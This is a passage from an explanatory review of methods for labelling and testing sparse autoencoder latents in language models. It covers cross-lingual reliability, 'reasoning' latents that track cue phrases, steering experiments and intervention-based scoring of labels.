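The labels also didn't always fit the sentences. Karne checked 60 of the failures by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label hardly covers that sentence in any language, so the latent's inactivity in Cyrillic doesn't show that the label is too general. Its activity in English and Russian suggests that the label leaves something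 out. The figure of 34.6% therefore includes some labels that are too specific, so it doesn't show that a typical label fails on a third of the relevant Cyrillic text.

A stronger explainer probably wouldn't solve the problem. Labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave almost the same ratio between the alphabets in layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36). Karne suggests that latents are more reliable on the kinds of text most common in training. English accounts for 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public web archive, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian appears online more often in the Latin alphabet than in Cyrillic. This order of frequency matches the results, but the study didn't vary the training data, so it can't confirm that frequency is the cause.

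Karne proposes showing the explainer examples in several languages, which might stop it from adding "in English" to a label that doesn't need it. This wouldn't reveal languages in which the latent is inactive on text that fits the label, because the explainer would still receive only passages that activate the latent. To find those languages, researchers have to translate activating passages and check whether the translations also activate the latent.

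Labels about meaning may still be appropriate despite these results. Averaged over all layers, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the latents that were active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. When one latent is inactive on a Serbian sentence, another may be active in its place. Karne did not look for such substitutes, so the results show that a particular latent is unreliable in Serbian, but not that the model fails to represent the subject.

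### Ambitious labels and simple triggers

Labels for abstract behaviour, such as "reasoning" or "deception", matter most to auditors and are the hardest to test. Researchers often find these latents by comparing two kinds of text and choosing the latents whose activity differs most between them. But text that contains reasoning also contains more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this method would also select a latent that responds only to those words.

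*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines latents chosen in this way, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The reasoning text was either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out, and the ordinary text came from the Pile. In each combination, the researchers took the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between a latent's average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation of its activation.

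They first inserted a few of each latent's most strongly activating tokens into ordinary text, for example by putting three at the beginning, scattering them throughout, or inserting short sequences. A latent that represents reasoning shouldn't activate just because these tokens are present.

In the 14 main combinations, this produced a large effect (a *d* of at least 0.8) for 23% to 66% of the latents. The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% also includes effects as small as 0.2. The paper classifies each latent by the strongest effect from any way of inserting tokens, which makes high figures more likely. The lower range is a better guide to how many of these latents respond mainly to particular words.

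The researchers then looked for counterexamples to the remaining latents, testing up to 20 from each combination and 248 in all. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what a latent might be responding to and wrote two kinds of text:

- text without reasoning that might activate the latent, which counted if the activation exceeded half the highest value on the original reasoning text
- paraphrases of the reasoning that had activated the latent most strongly, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that value.

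It had up to ten rounds, and could stop early once it had three of each.

None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal openings such as "We are given". A label describing these phrases would be narrower and more accurate than "reasoning".

The standard was very strict, however. Three counterexamples of each kind show that a label's precision and recall are below 100%, but not how far below. Even the best label for the invented "stop" latent has hundreds of exceptions, so a persistent search would find three of each kind for it too. Counting how often the latents were active on a random sample of paraphrases would show how inaccurate "reasoning" is as a label. Running the same search on latents whose labels are not in doubt would also help.

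The paper also gives a theoretical reason why an SAE might pick out the phrases and not the reasoning. Suppose the activations for reasoning text have two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other is the reasoning itself, which varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. The model represents both as a list of activations *h*, and the SAE looks for a list of numbers *z* that makes

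‖*h* − *Wz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, where *W* contains the directions. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *z*. If the directions are at right angles to one another, the best solution reduces every component of *h* by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

Suppose the cue has a size of 1, and the reasoning has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions, so each component is typically about 0.1. With λ at 0.6, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. A component of the reasoning stays nonzero only if it is larger than 0.3, three times its typical size. If the components are normally distributed, this happens for about one in 370. The SAE therefore keeps most of the cue and almost none of the reasoning, although both started out equally strong.

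This argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If part of reasoning had one, the SAE could represent that part as easily as it represents the cue. The researchers describe the model as a simplification that motivates their tests. They also limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by comparing texts. They leave open the possibility that a latent might mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many latents.

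### What a latent makes the model write

The same researchers steered Gemma 3 12B with the three "reasoning" latents that ranked highest in one combination. They added each latent's direction to the model's activations at twice its highest recorded strength and compared the model's accuracy on two question sets, AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Questions | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
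|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* calls the changes minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steering may have stopped the model from answering properly. All three latents would have disappointed someone who steered with them to improve the model's reasoning. However, the test used only one steering strength, and benchmark accuracy doesn't show what the latents made the model write.

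Labels written from activating text describe the model's input, and the usual scores don't measure whether they also predict its output. Paulo and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' 2023 study of neurons as evidence that a label's score poorly predicts what happens when researchers change the neuron's activation.

Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6. The latent tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, but an explainer would have to make much the same prediction as the subject model to recognise such places. An explainer that is shown which words become more likely only has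 to notice that they concern reputation. Parkhamchuk and Payne were concerned with the same kind of latent when they rejected seven of Delphi's labels for describing the input instead of the output.

To label a latent by its effect on the model's output, Paulo and colleagues take prompts that activate the latent and cut each one off at the first token where the latent is active. They strengthen the latent there and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. An explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, summarises ten such lists. In one of its worked examples, the tokens "4" and "10" become more likely after a line of algebra and "one" after two ordinary phrases, and the label is "numbers".

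They then score the label on 30 other prompts. The subject model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent strengthened. A scorer reads each continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and gives a probability that the label comes next. The intervention score is

*S* = average of [log *p*(*z* | *i*) − log *p*(*z* | *g*)]

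where *z* is the label, *i* is the text written with the latent strengthened, *g* is the text written normally, and *p* is the scorer's probability. If the label's log-probability is −9 after the normal text and −7 after the altered text, the difference is 2, which means that the altered text made the label about seven times as likely.

Strengthening the latent more would easily inflate the score. With enough strengthening, a model will repeat one word whatever the prompt, and almost any latent would then seem to have a clear effect. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed strength, defined as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another) between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the change. For each latent, they adjust the amount added until the divergence is within about 10% of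 a chosen value.

Latents from trained SAEs had higher intervention scores than those from a random SAE, and labels scored higher than the same labels shuffled between latents, so the score measures something about both the latents and their labels. In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, meaning that latents whose input was hard to describe tended to have output that was somewhat easier to describe. This supports the idea that a low fuzzing score sometimes comes from describing a latent's input when the label should describe its output, but a slight correlation is weak evidence about any particular latent. There was almost no correlation in early layers, where intervention scores were low for every latent. There was also almost none in layer 41, the model's last, and the reason is unclear.

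The intervention score should help detect some labels that are too general. A label like "words" is about as likely after the altered text as after the normal text, so it would score close to zero. The score is probably less useful for detecting labels that are too specific. Suppose a latent promotes words about reputation in general, and its label is "reputation in business". The altered text makes "reputation" more likely, but it may barely change the probability that "in business" follows, unless the text is clearly about something other than business. The label could then score nearly as well as "reputation" alone.

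The scorer's worked examples may add a preference for broad labels. One labels the sentence "My favorite food is oranges" as "fruits and vegetables", although the sentence provides no evidence about vegetables. *FADE*'s faithfulness score, which counts continuations that fit the label, could also be perfect for an overly broad label, because every continuation about oranges fits "fruits and vegetables".

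All the prompts in this test activate the latent naturally. People who steer a model usually strengthen a latent in any text they like, including text where it would normally be inactive. The label "reputation" might not predict what the latent does to a recipe or a piece of code, and testing that would require such prompts.

### What a label has to state

An auditor who watches a latent for signs of deception needs to know both what its label describes and where the label has been tested. The label "political leaders" would be more useful with a note that the latent is active on English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian text, is less reliable on Cyrillic Serbian, and hasn't been tested in other languages. A program can add this note from test results, so the explainer doesn't have to write it.

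Such a test can be small if the latent is often inactive on translations. Suppose researchers translate 20 activating passages. If the latent is inactive on 35% of all translations, the chance of seeing no failures in the 20 is about 0.02%. If it is inactive on only 7%, the chance is 23%, and lowering it to 5% would take about 40 passages. The researchers should record activity at every token and have someone check that each passage contains the labelled subject. Otherwise a failure could mean that the label was already wrong in the original language.

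A label used for steering has to describe the latent's effect on output and state the steering strength and kinds of prompt that researchers tested. A label that describes only the input can't replace it, as the "reasoning" latents show. When both input and output matter, two short labels are better than one combined label because each can have its own score. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote a label about a latent's next token, which detection couldn't test fairly. With a separate entry for output, an intervention test could have judged that label.
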